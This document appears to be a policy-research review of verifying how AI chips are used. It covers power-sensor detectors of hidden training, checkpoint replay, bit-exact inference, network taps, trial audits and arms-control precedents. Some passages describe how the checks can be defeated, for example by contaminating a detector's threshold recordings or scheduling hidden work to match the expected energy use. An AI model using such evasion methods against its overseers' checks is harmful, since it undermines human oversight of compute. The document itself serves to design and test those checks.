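Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current a chip draws could reveal undeclared work. He clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He used the recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, writing answers or sitting idle) to build a detector that flags anything different, without using any examples of training.

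The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At the same rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would need a way to combine or filter them.

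Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98%. Against some disguises that the detectors hadn't learned from, detection rates fell as low as 48% and 43%, respectively. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate to at least 98% by adding a second test that checks for each update to the model.

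Kimpson's approach avoids the need for examples of training, but it depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. The detector uses some of them to learn what permitted work looks like and others to set the threshold for an alarm. He tried several faulty combinations:

| Recordings used | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| All permitted work to learn from; writing answers and idle time for the threshold | Caught all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
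| Only writing answers, for both purposes | Alarm usually already on when training started | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time |
| Only writing answers to learn from; idle time added for the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |
| As in the first row, but with a little training mixed into the threshold recordings | Missed the best-hidden training run completely | Fewer alarms than before |

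An auditor would quickly notice the fault in the second row. The faults in the last two rows are more dangerous, because when a detector never raises an alarm, the auditor can't tell whether it is faulty or the developer is following the rules. Adding 18 five-second periods of training to 340 of permitted work was enough to cause the fault in the last row, so the auditor has to supervise the recordings.

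An alarm also doesn't mean that someone trained a model. Test programs that had nothing to do with AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, kept Kimpson's alarm on 99.8% of the time. His 168-million-parameter model was tiny by current standards, and he didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The amount of energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the developer controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a perfect meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity. It is the smaller of two limits:

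energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + s

capacity limit = g × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work takes between r_low and r_high units of energy per operation, and hidden work takes at least r_hidden. The term s covers uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and g is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format.

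Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation. Suppose also that hidden work uses 0.5 units per operation in a format twice as fast, and that overheads are known exactly. The energy limit on hidden work is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 40% of capacity, and the capacity limit is 2 × 0.5, or 100%. The lower limit applies, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 40% of capacity.

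Using measurements from Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues get a worst case of 116%, which can exceed 100% because of the faster number format. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule they designed to match the expected energy use could still hide at least 41%. The bound falls to 5.9% when the auditor can also rerun the declared work under known conditions and apply other restrictions.

This is strong evidence for combining hardware and software checks, but even 5.9% is a lot of compute for a large developer. For 100,000 H100s over 90 days, that share would be about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the European Commission's 10^25 threshold.

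### Job records, code and saved model states

Job records list each job's label, chips and times, and the training code shows what the job was supposed to do. Neither proves that the job ran. Saved copies of the model provide better evidence, because each one should follow from the one before. To check this by replay, the auditor loads a saved copy, runs the recorded code on the recorded data for the same number of steps, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The saved copy must include the training software's internal state as well as the weights.

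Replaying a large run in full would take as much compute as the original run, so the auditor picks parts of it to replay. If the developer in the 90-day example saved the model every 1,000 steps, there would be 1,100 stretches to choose from. Replaying one stretch would take 1,000 H100s about four days at 35% utilisation, so 30 stretches would take about four months. Saving every 100 steps would reduce the time for 30 stretches to 12 days, but the 11,000 saved copies would need at least 22 petabytes of storage for the weights alone.

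Choosing carefully which stretches of training to replay could reduce the computation an audit needs. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies audits of fine-tuning in which the developer seals records of the model's error and the size of its updates, and the auditor uses rankings based on these records to help decide what to replay. The auditor should still choose some stretches at random, so that the developer can't predict which ones won't be checked.

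A successful replay shows that the declared work is real, but not that the chips did nothing else during those hours. To rule that out, the auditor has to account for the rest of the chips' time and capacity, and power sensors and network taps help with this.

### Why the same job can give different numbers

Replay is difficult because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip processes together.

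Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are mostly predictable. When he kept the conditions the same, standard software gave identical results down to the last bit. The exceptions came from operations in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. For an exact replay of inference, he says the developer should record:

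- the chip model
- the exact model weights
- how the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

Only the last item changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of four Nvidia GPU types. It exactly reproduced the main building blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, so an auditor wouldn't necessarily need the same chips as the developer.

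For a model with 100 billion active parameters, he estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day would need only about three server processors for the basic arithmetic, or at least ten times as many once the work of imitating the chips' rounding is included. An alternative is to force the chip to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it handles. An earlier version of this method reduced the number of requests a system could handle by about 20%, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its newer version slows the system very little.

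Cankaya tested only inference. Training more often uses operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, especially in the backward pass. Developers can replace these operations, but the replacements are slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown for their proof system.

Auditors can instead accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026) replays training on different hardware and compares the calculated updates, allowing for the variation that correctly reported runs produce. For inference, *DiFR* (2025) tests whether a model's answers fit the declared model and settings, allowing for ordinary numerical noise.

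Comparing fingerprints can't allow for a tolerance, so the method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses fingerprints only for the records and checks the computation by comparing the numbers themselves. Exact replay is better where practical, because a tolerance lets a dishonest developer hide some information or extra work in differences the auditor would accept.

### One request through the low-trust system

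Cankaya's working paper for MIRI combines network taps with replay in a system for states that don't trust each other. The sealed evaluation room is its second half. It is a design, and nobody has built the whole system. A customer's request would go through it as follows:

1. **Tap.** The request enters a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies them along with everything else on the cable, without identifying any of it.
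2. **Commitment.** The tap calculates fingerprints of the traffic and sends them to both sides. The developer keeps a copy of the traffic and recalculates the fingerprints, which confirms that the auditor received nothing else. It also writes a list of which fingerprints belong to which request.
3. **Random challenge.** Later, the auditor picks fingerprints at random, including those of this request. The developer puts the matching traffic into the sealed room, with the model and the settings needed for an exact replay.
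4. **Recomputation.** The room's separate computers check the fingerprints, run the request again and apply the agreed rules, as described earlier.
5. **Disclosure.** If the computers agree, the room releases a short result to both sides. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the fingerprints that the auditor picked.

If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the developer fails the check. If the replay produces a different answer, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault, so the mismatch leads to an investigation. There is also an investigation if the computers' results differ.

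With 3,200 random challenges, the auditor would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% were false. That guarantee, however, depends on several assumptions:

- **All the chips are known.** A tap can't copy traffic from a data centre that the auditor has never heard of. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips entirely outside the scope of their tap, so the system relies on a good stock audit.
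- **The tapped cables are the only way in or out.** Guards and sensors have to watch the entrances, the cabling and the area around the building, and check for suspicious radio or sound signals.
- **The equipment was installed correctly.** The working paper doesn't cover how to do this securely.
- **The traffic can be reproduced.** Almost everything that leaves the servers has to follow from what went in. Cankaya asks engineers how feasible this is, since much of the traffic has nothing to do with AI models.
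- **Each side has a computer it can trust.** The computers in the room also mustn't share the same flaw.
- **A cheater wants to avoid being caught.** Random checks do little to deter a state that is willing to break the agreement openly.

The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a separate group, with taps only on the cables connecting the group to the outside. A large training run would need one guarded area around the entire cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it.

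### Checking the audit equipment together

Each side will worry that the other has tampered with the equipment, and inspecting the chips inside it isn't enough to rule that out. Cankaya cites researchers who changed how a chip behaved by altering the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He therefore limits joint inspection to simple parts that contain no computing logic. For example, a basic fibre splitter is just strands of glass fused together, so both sides can examine it under a microscope. If the parts are easy to replace, either side can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

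For more complicated devices, the two sides compare outputs. The developer can check the tap's fingerprints, as in the second step above, but a rigged device might also send signals through the timing of its messages or small changes in the light. To prevent this, the developer's equipment resends each message in a standard form, and the auditor's device checks a copy to confirm that the contents are the same.

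Some devices also need random numbers that neither side can control. For example, the developer and the auditor can each secretly pick a digit, exchange commitments to their choices, and then reveal them. They add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 5 give 2. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chose at random, because both choices were final before either was revealed.

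To check the code, both sides first read the source code and agree on what it should do. Each side then compiles it separately, using the same tools and settings, and they compare fingerprints of the two programs. If the fingerprints match, both sides sign the program. The equipment runs only programs that have both signatures.

The auditor may still need to run the replay on a powerful computer that is too complex to check this way. In Cankaya's design, that computer receives the inputs but not the developer's claimed answer, so it can't copy that answer. A small, trusted device then compares the computer's answer with the developer's.

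The two sides should also test power sensors on known workloads. In Kimpson's experiment, the detector in the third row of the table flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test run would have exposed the fault. The detector in the last row missed the best-hidden run but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so the tests should also include training that is hard to distinguish from permitted work.

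### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Taps, sensors and replay are part of a broader plan that Baker and colleagues published in July 2025. They propose six layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months:

| Layer | What it could verify alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What the chips ran, from records they produce themselves | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
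| Network taps | Whether the data that chips exchange fits the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power and other physical sensors, with replay | Whether the declared jobs are real and add up to the total computing | Needs new sensors and probably separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about and are willing to report | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
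| Interviews with staff | Any violation that inconsistent answers reveal | Some people can lie without being detected |
| National intelligence agencies | Any violation they can discover, including hidden data centres | Hard for other countries to verify |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The first three layers, which are technical, would each need their own way of looking for undeclared chips as well as the devices in the table, because a sensor can't measure a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade all three for now. The last three layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

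### How much a second check adds

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent". This matters a great deal for how much protection they provide together.

Suppose a log check catches 70 of every 100 violations and a power sensor catches 60. If the two checks are independent, the sensor catches 60% of the 30 violations that the log check misses, or 18, so together they catch 88.

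Now suppose both checks rely on the same list of chips, and 20 out of 100 violations happen on chips that aren't on it. Both checks miss those 20. Together they catch 88% of the other 80, or about 70, which is roughly what the log check seemed to catch alone.

This calculation assumes that the 70% and 60% come from tests on listed chips, which is probably how a developer and auditor would test the two checks. If those rates already included the cases with unlisted chips, the checks together would catch 77.5% of cases.

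A third check that relies on the same list wouldn't help much. If it caught half of the violations on listed chips, the share of all violations caught would rise from 70% to 75%, and no number of such checks could take it above 80%. A whistleblower programme that caught half of all violations, whether or not the chips were on the list, would raise the share to 85%.

Checks can share dependencies. Taps and sensors both rely on the same guards and the same chip inventory. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on many of the same employees. Attestation may fail along with any other check that relies on the chipmaker being trustworthy. Before combining detection rates, the auditor should list what would disable each check and look for anything that appears more than once.

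More checks also cause more false alarms. If two independent checks have false alarm rates of 2% and 3% for an honest developer, at least one of them will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Acting only when both checks raise an alarm would almost eliminate false alarms, but the auditor would then catch only 42% of violations. It makes more sense to investigate after a single alarm. If a sensor flagged the 512 H100s in the log entry, the auditor could ask for the records of those 12 hours and replay some of the requests before anyone alleged a violation.

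### New chips or additions to existing data centres

Developers and governments could wait for chips and data centres with these checks built in, or add taps and sensors to the ones they already have.

Baker and colleagues think that features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, argues that future data centres should treat the ability to prove what they are running as a security goal from the start. He would link the chips' attestations to tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered the building. The auditor could then check whether anyone had physical access to a chip, which would address one of attestation's main weaknesses. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also describes commercial benefits. Cloud companies could prove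 that nobody had altered their customers' work, and governments might allow more chip exports if they could check how buyers used them.

The main argument against waiting for new AI hardware is that, as Cankaya points out, it takes years to develop. He wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months. Old chips could also remain in use. Even if every chip sold from 2029 had perfect verification features, the developer in the earlier example could still have 100,000 H100s without them, enough to do 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Rival states would also still have no accepted way to prove that a new chip contained no hidden backdoor.

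Adding equipment to existing data centres still poses technical problems. Engineers haven't yet shown that splitters work reliably on the fastest internal links under realistic conditions, and nobody has built the most secure version of the traffic-cleaning device that Cankaya wants. His target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the 2025 price quoted earlier, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, so the equipment would have to cost under $300 million, and ideally under $30 million. Guarding the site could add a lot to the cost.

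Adding equipment now is probably better, as long as chipmakers develop better security features at the same time. A company audit under one country's laws could begin with attestation on chips that support it and power meters on the racks, because the developer and auditor may both be willing to trust the chipmaker. Rival states would have to rely mainly on inspectors and staff until the technical checks had survived serious attempts to defeat them. The advice in a reply to comments on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, is to start with inference and rely on tests of finished models until training can be verified. That order fits the evidence, since exact replay already works for inference on several types of chip, but it would leave the largest training runs without this kind of check for now.

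## Trial audits before anyone relies on the results

Replay, power sensors and sealed rooms have so far been tried on only a few chips or exist only as designs. An audit would have to combine them with inventories, logs and interviews across a whole company. A developer and an auditor can find out whether this works in a trial audit, whose findings have no consequences for compliance. No one should rely on audit findings for decisions, such as accepting that a developer has kept to a limit, until after the trial.

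### Why an untested audit should carry no consequences

Before a trial, nobody knows how often an audit procedure gives the wrong result. Suppose a regulator commissions 100 audits, and the developer is hiding something in five of them. If the procedure catches 80% of violations, four of the five lead to an alarm. If 10% of the honest developers set off an alarm, there are nine or ten false alarms, and only about 30% of alarms are correct. With a false alarm rate of 1%, about 81% would be correct. A regulator who doesn't know which of these rates applies can't reasonably fine a developer because of an alarm.

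The machine time an audit will take is also uncertain. One proposed check is a memory wipe, in which the operator overwrites everything a machine has stored and proves that it has done so, leaving no room for undeclared data. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of early experiments at Amodo, estimates that this takes about 24 hours for a GB200, an Nvidia system with Blackwell GPUs, because disks write slowly. Without the disks, the estimate falls to about 43 minutes for one tray of the system. A monthly wipe would therefore take up 3.3% of the machine's time with the disks or 0.1% without them, and a clause that required only "a memory wipe" could mean either.

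An audit can also leak secrets, and a leak can't be undone. A trial on a cluster running an old model lets the developer find out whether auditors can work out a model's size from the readings they take away, without exposing a current model.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends that states start with a limited system so they can learn whether the costs and security risks are acceptable while the stakes are low. He found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had weaker predecessors. For instance, American and Soviet inspectors inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

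A developer with little at stake in a trial has little reason to hide anything well. The trial therefore measures honest mistakes better than deliberate evasion. A developer could also prolong the trial to put off a binding audit, so the agreement needs to set a date when the trial ends.

The two sides should also agree on what happens if the auditor finds a real violation. An auditor can promise not to report a poor asset register to a regulator, but can't promise immunity to a company that holds smuggled chips.

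### Four stages

A trial can start on paper and add chips, sites and people as the two sides fix what goes wrong.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through on paper | Both sides apply the protocol to invented records | Vague terms, missing permissions | Whether the real records exist |
| One cluster with a known history | The auditor examines a small cluster whose work a referee has recorded | Measurement errors | Scale, mixed hardware, rented sites |
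| Full cycle | The auditor covers the whole company for one period, alongside the developer's own accounts | Cost, delays, gaps in the logs | Errors that both sets of accounts share |
| Repeat | A second auditor does the work again | How much the result depends on the auditor | Errors built into the protocol |

The walk-through takes a few days in a meeting room. The developer and the auditor work from the same invented inventory and workload log, calculate the totals separately and compare them. If one gets 100,000 H100-equivalents and the other 115,000, the conversion table is ambiguous. They can also talk through awkward events, such as a server leaving for repair in the middle of the count. The cloud company's staff should attend, because they may be the only people who know that their contract forbids photographs.

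In the next stage, the developer might set aside 512 H100s for four weeks, or about 344,000 GPU-hours. It would run a prepared schedule of training, inference and idle time while an independent referee records what the chips actually do. The auditor would get only the developer's declaration and the access that the protocol allows.

In a trial audit, the auditor can check its estimates against the right answer, which a normal audit never provides. If the auditor estimates the training compute of five runs and is off by +8%, −3%, +5%, +1% and +9%, the average error is +4%, so the auditor is probably counting something that the agreed rule leaves out. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread around their average, is five percentage points.

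After correcting for the 4%, the tolerance would need to be about 15%, because five runs give only an uncertain estimate of the spread. That figure comes from the usual formula for predicting one more result, t × s × √(1 + 1/n), where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs and t is 2.78 for five runs at 95% confidence. A tolerance of two standard deviations, or 10%, would ignore that uncertainty. The two sides would need more runs to justify a tighter tolerance.

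In the full cycle, the auditor covers every site for a normal reporting period while the developer closes its own books as usual. Companies similarly run their old and new accounting systems together for a while when they switch. Either the auditor's or the developer's figures may be wrong, but the two sides can investigate each difference. They should also record staff hours, lost chip time and the number of days before the report was ready.

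The second auditor should work from the same frozen records and draw a new random sample, without seeing the first auditor's report. For chip counts, the two totals should be nearly identical. Job labels are harder. If the two auditors label the same 200 jobs and agree on 170, they agree 85% of the time. But if each of them calls 80% of the jobs "capabilities", they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

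κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

The auditors achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Their labels would be a poor basis for a cap on capabilities research until the definitions improved.

### Planting discrepancies by agreement

The referee can plant discrepancies and count how many the auditors find, because no one can tell from the auditors' findings alone how many problems they missed. A few people at the developer know about the plan, but the site staff and the auditors don't know how many discrepancies there are or where they are.

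For a chip count, the referee might add the serial numbers of servers that are elsewhere to the trial declaration, or leave out servers that are present. For a workload log, the referee might relabel jobs or remove some hours. Before the audit starts, the referee gives both sides a commitment to the list of these changes, so that nobody can later claim the referee planted an awkward finding.

The whole exercise should use a separate trial copy of the records, because altering the real asset register could mislead the company's financial auditors or an export official. The referee also needs authority to stop the exercise if the auditor is about to report a planted discrepancy to someone outside it.

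Each planted discrepancy should be as large as the problem the audit is supposed to find. An inventory sample designed to detect 1,000 missing chips will probably not include one particular missing chip, so overlooking that chip doesn't mean the audit failed. A trial of this sample should count the 1,000 missing chips together as one planted discrepancy.

Some trial periods should contain nothing planted for the auditor to find. These periods show how often the auditor raises a false alarm. They are also needed because auditors who know there is always something to find may keep looking until they find it.

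The referee should also plant something undeclared, such as a small cluster at an unlisted address. Baker writes that international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspections were going on. An audit with the same weakness could score very well in a trial that planted errors only at declared sites.

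### What a clean record proves

Finding every planted discrepancy is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the auditor misses a share p of discrepancies, the chance of finding all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest miss rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor finds all 20 discrepancies in a trial audit, the 95% upper confidence limit on the auditor's miss rate is still about 14%, or one in seven. The auditor would have to find 59 out of 59 discrepancies to bring the limit down to 5%. For larger numbers, the limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of discrepancies.

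| Planted discrepancies | Highest plausible miss rate if the auditor found all | Highest plausible miss rate if the auditor missed one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

If the two sides want to allow one miss and still keep the limit at 5%, they need 93 plants. They must choose the number beforehand, because a developer that kept adding plants until the record looked good would invalidate the calculation.

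A sampling plan can work as designed and still fail this test. The sample of 299 chips in the earlier count had a 5% chance of missing a loss of 1,000 chips. Its chance of catching 20 such losses in a row is 0.95^20, or 36%, and its chance of catching 59 is only about 5%. To have a good chance of passing, a procedure needs a true miss rate well below the limit being tested. The auditor would find all 59 losses about 55% of the time with a true miss rate of 1%, and 94% of the time with a rate of 0.1%.

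It therefore makes sense to test the steps separately. The chance that a missing server falls into the sample can be calculated, so the trial only needs to test whether the auditor notices when one does. The referee can plant dozens of such discrepancies in one visit. But one audit can include only a few undeclared clusters. Nobody is likely to run 59 trials of that kind, so confidence in the search for them will have to come from the quality of the sales records and other evidence.

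The formula also assumes that the discrepancies are independent and resemble those a real audit would need to catch. A trial with 59 relabelled training jobs, all disguised in the same way, reveals little about how well the audit would catch a different disguise. The formula would put the miss rate of Kimpson's power sensor below 1.6%, because the sensor caught all 188 staged episodes of hidden training. But Kimpson staged the episodes himself, on one chip, with a small set of disguises. The sensor's one false alarm in 8.8 hours is even less informative, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every two hours.

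### Testing what the auditors could infer

Even if a developer confirms that no auditor left with a file, the auditors may still deduce secrets from information they were allowed to see. The simplest test is to ask them to try to deduce secrets during a trial audit.

Before the trial, the developer gives the referee a list of secrets that the audit shouldn't reveal, such as a model's active parameter count, the number of training tokens, the largest customer or the start date of the next training run. Afterwards, the auditors answer questions about these secrets, using their notes and memory. Outside experts who had no access answer the same questions from public information. If the auditors do clearly better, the audit leaked information about the secrets.

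With 12 multiple-choice questions, the outsiders might get four right and the auditors nine. If the auditors knew no more than the outsiders and had a one-in-three chance on each question, they would get nine or more right about 0.4% of the time. The developer would then look at which questions the auditors got right, and perhaps replace hourly power readings with daily ones.

The referee should tell the auditors no more than their total score, because confirming individual guesses would reveal the secrets. The auditors' answers need the same protection as the secrets.

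The evidence may reveal a developer's training methods even if the auditors fail to work them out. The auditors may be experts in inventories rather than AI models, and a foreign intelligence service could spend months on the same data. A second group that understands AI models should also try, using a copy of everything that left the building. A few weeks of their time would cost far less than a leaked training method.

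### Conditions for reliance and for going back

The two sides should write down what counts as success before they see any results. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the outcome can ask for another trial, and a government in a hurry can declare a bad result good enough.

They should also decide separately for each claim. The chip count may be ready for reliance while the job labels still need work. For a chip count, the conditions might be:

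| Subject | Ready for reliance if | Back to trial if |
|---|---|---|
| Missed discrepancies | The auditor recognises all 59 planted in the sample, or all but one of 93 | The auditor misses two of the next 50, or a real violation emerges that the audit should have caught |
| False alarms | The inquiry clears every honest discrepancy within 30 days | Two inquiries in a year remain open after 30 days |
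| Second auditor | The two counts differ by less than the tolerance | A later repeat differs by more |
| Secrecy | The auditors do no better than outsiders on the listed secrets | Someone confirms a leak |
| Cost | The audit takes less than 1% of chip time | It takes more in two periods running |
| Coverage | The trial included every type of site and chip | Untested types exceed an agreed share of the stock |

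These numbers are only suggestions, but the parties can calculate the effects of any such rule. If the auditor's true miss rate is 1%, the rule about two misses in 50 would send a good procedure back to trial about 9% of the time. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, the rule would send the procedure back about 97% of the time. To apply the rule, the referee has to keep planting discrepancies after people start relying on the results. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

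Audit results can also be relied on gradually. The findings might first be published in a report, then used to justify follow-up questions, and only later used to determine whether a developer has broken a limit.

Returning an audit to the trial stage shouldn't suspend the compute limit. Otherwise, a developer that wanted more compute would benefit from making the audit fail. The parties should agree on a cruder method to use in the meantime, such as making more site visits and assuming that any unexplained chips were training at full speed.

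### Three precedents from arms control

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years neither country ratified it. The Reagan administration argued that distant earthquake sensors couldn't measure the size of an explosion accurately enough. It preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened it.

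In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried both methods together. The United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and the Soviet Union set off one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. Each explosion was between 100 and 150 kilotons, and scientists from both countries measured both. Each government also gave the other data on five of its earlier tests, which helped to calibrate the earthquake sensors.

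The United States and the Soviet Union signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol allowed each side to use the cable method on the other's tests if they were planned above 50 kilotons. Relations had also improved greatly by then, so the experiment wasn't the only reason they agreed. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never had a Soviet test to measure under the new rules.

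A compute trial could likewise have both sides measure the same event. However, an underground explosion happens once, at an announced place, and the host can't easily alter the shock wave. Training goes on for months, sometimes at several sites, and the developer controls how much energy each operation takes. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) goes further and argues that AI offers no physical signal like the neutrons that inspectors once used to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. That is true of a model's intentions, the article's subject, but too pessimistic about chip stocks, because chips are physical objects and draw power.

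From 1988, more than a dozen of the states negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention ran trial inspections, mostly at civilian chemical plants in their own countries, and reported their findings to the conference in Geneva. Britain also practised challenge inspections at military sites. Negotiators used these results to work out the rules on routine inspections and managed access, and the convention opened for signature in January 1993.

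The trials revealed practical problems, such as how long an inspection took and which commercial secrets it exposed. They were a weaker test of whether inspectors could detect cheating, because the inspectors often worked for the same government as the host.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that dual use makes AI harder to inspect than chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use, while the same GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers ingredients with ordinary uses in products such as ink, so the contrast isn't quite so sharp. Still, an inspector at a chemical plant can take a sample and test it for a particular substance. According to Oxford AIGI, the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. A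 developer can also change what a cluster does in minutes, without changing the equipment.

The exercises by Britain and Norway are the closest match for the secrecy problem. The two countries began planning together in 2007 to find out whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could follow a warhead through dismantlement without learning how it was built. In the 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspecting country. A radioactive cobalt source took the place of plutonium in a mock weapon. The inspectors used seals, managed access and an information barrier that the two countries had developed together. A second exercise followed in Britain in 2010.

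The exercises by Britain and Norway showed that inspectors could keep track of an object they weren't allowed to examine. They didn't solve how to prove that the object was a genuine weapon, and no disarmament treaty followed. A compute log has the same weakness, since its entries may be false from the start. But the two countries are allies and worked with a single mock object, whereas a compute audit may face a determined opponent and millions of computing jobs.

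Swapping roles would be easy to copy. A developer's engineers could audit a university cluster under the draft protocol before their own company is audited. They would probably then understand better which records an auditor needs.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the nuclear experience to recommend preparing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. It also proposes an exchange between verification experts. The test ban supports the advice to prepare early. The treaty was stalled for 16 years, but once both governments wanted it, the protocol was ready less than two years after the experiment.

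### Compute trials by December 2026

No developer or auditor appears to have published an audit of the compute on a working frontier cluster. The existing trials are laboratory demonstrations, tests on a few racks, and assessments inside companies of subjects other than compute.

The most advanced demonstration of a cryptographic proof is probably FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. On one H100, FlashProve processed about 110 tokens per second. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds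 on an ordinary processor.

Producing a proof with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running the model normally. At that rate, proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to the cost of serving customers, and proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match, so someone independent would have to check. FlashProve also doesn't show what the rest of the fleet was doing.

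Two companies are testing equipment on racks of servers. One of them, Amodo Design, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot checks the recorded work with DiFR, the method for testing whether answers fit the declared model and settings.

The other company, a startup called Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This is the better design for a trial because the company selling the equipment doesn't choose the tests. Amodo's essay gives no detection rates for either project, and neither project covers a frontier developer's training cluster.

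The pilot assessments under way at OpenAI don't cover compute, so they won't produce an error rate for a chip count or a workload log. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, and its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. A compute trial should also require auditors to list the questions they couldn't assess.

David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey from 1 December, that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". He expects that if countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to reopen. David isn't an expert and relied heavily on AI agents, and he recommends that readers start instead with Tom Milton's 23 October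 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. But Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western specialists, also say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

Much of the current verification work focuses on inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports this work but warns against relying on it alone. Checks on inference could help enforce a complete pause on training, while checks on training would allow some of it to continue under agreed limits.

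To start with a small trial of training checks, a developer could set aside 512 older chips, train a model that it doesn't mind revealing, and let two auditors estimate the compute while a referee holds the true figure. The auditors could use logs, power meters and replay, all of which already exist. At the training speed assumed earlier, four weeks of training would use about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the European Commission's 10^25 threshold, but enough to measure the error in the auditors' estimates.
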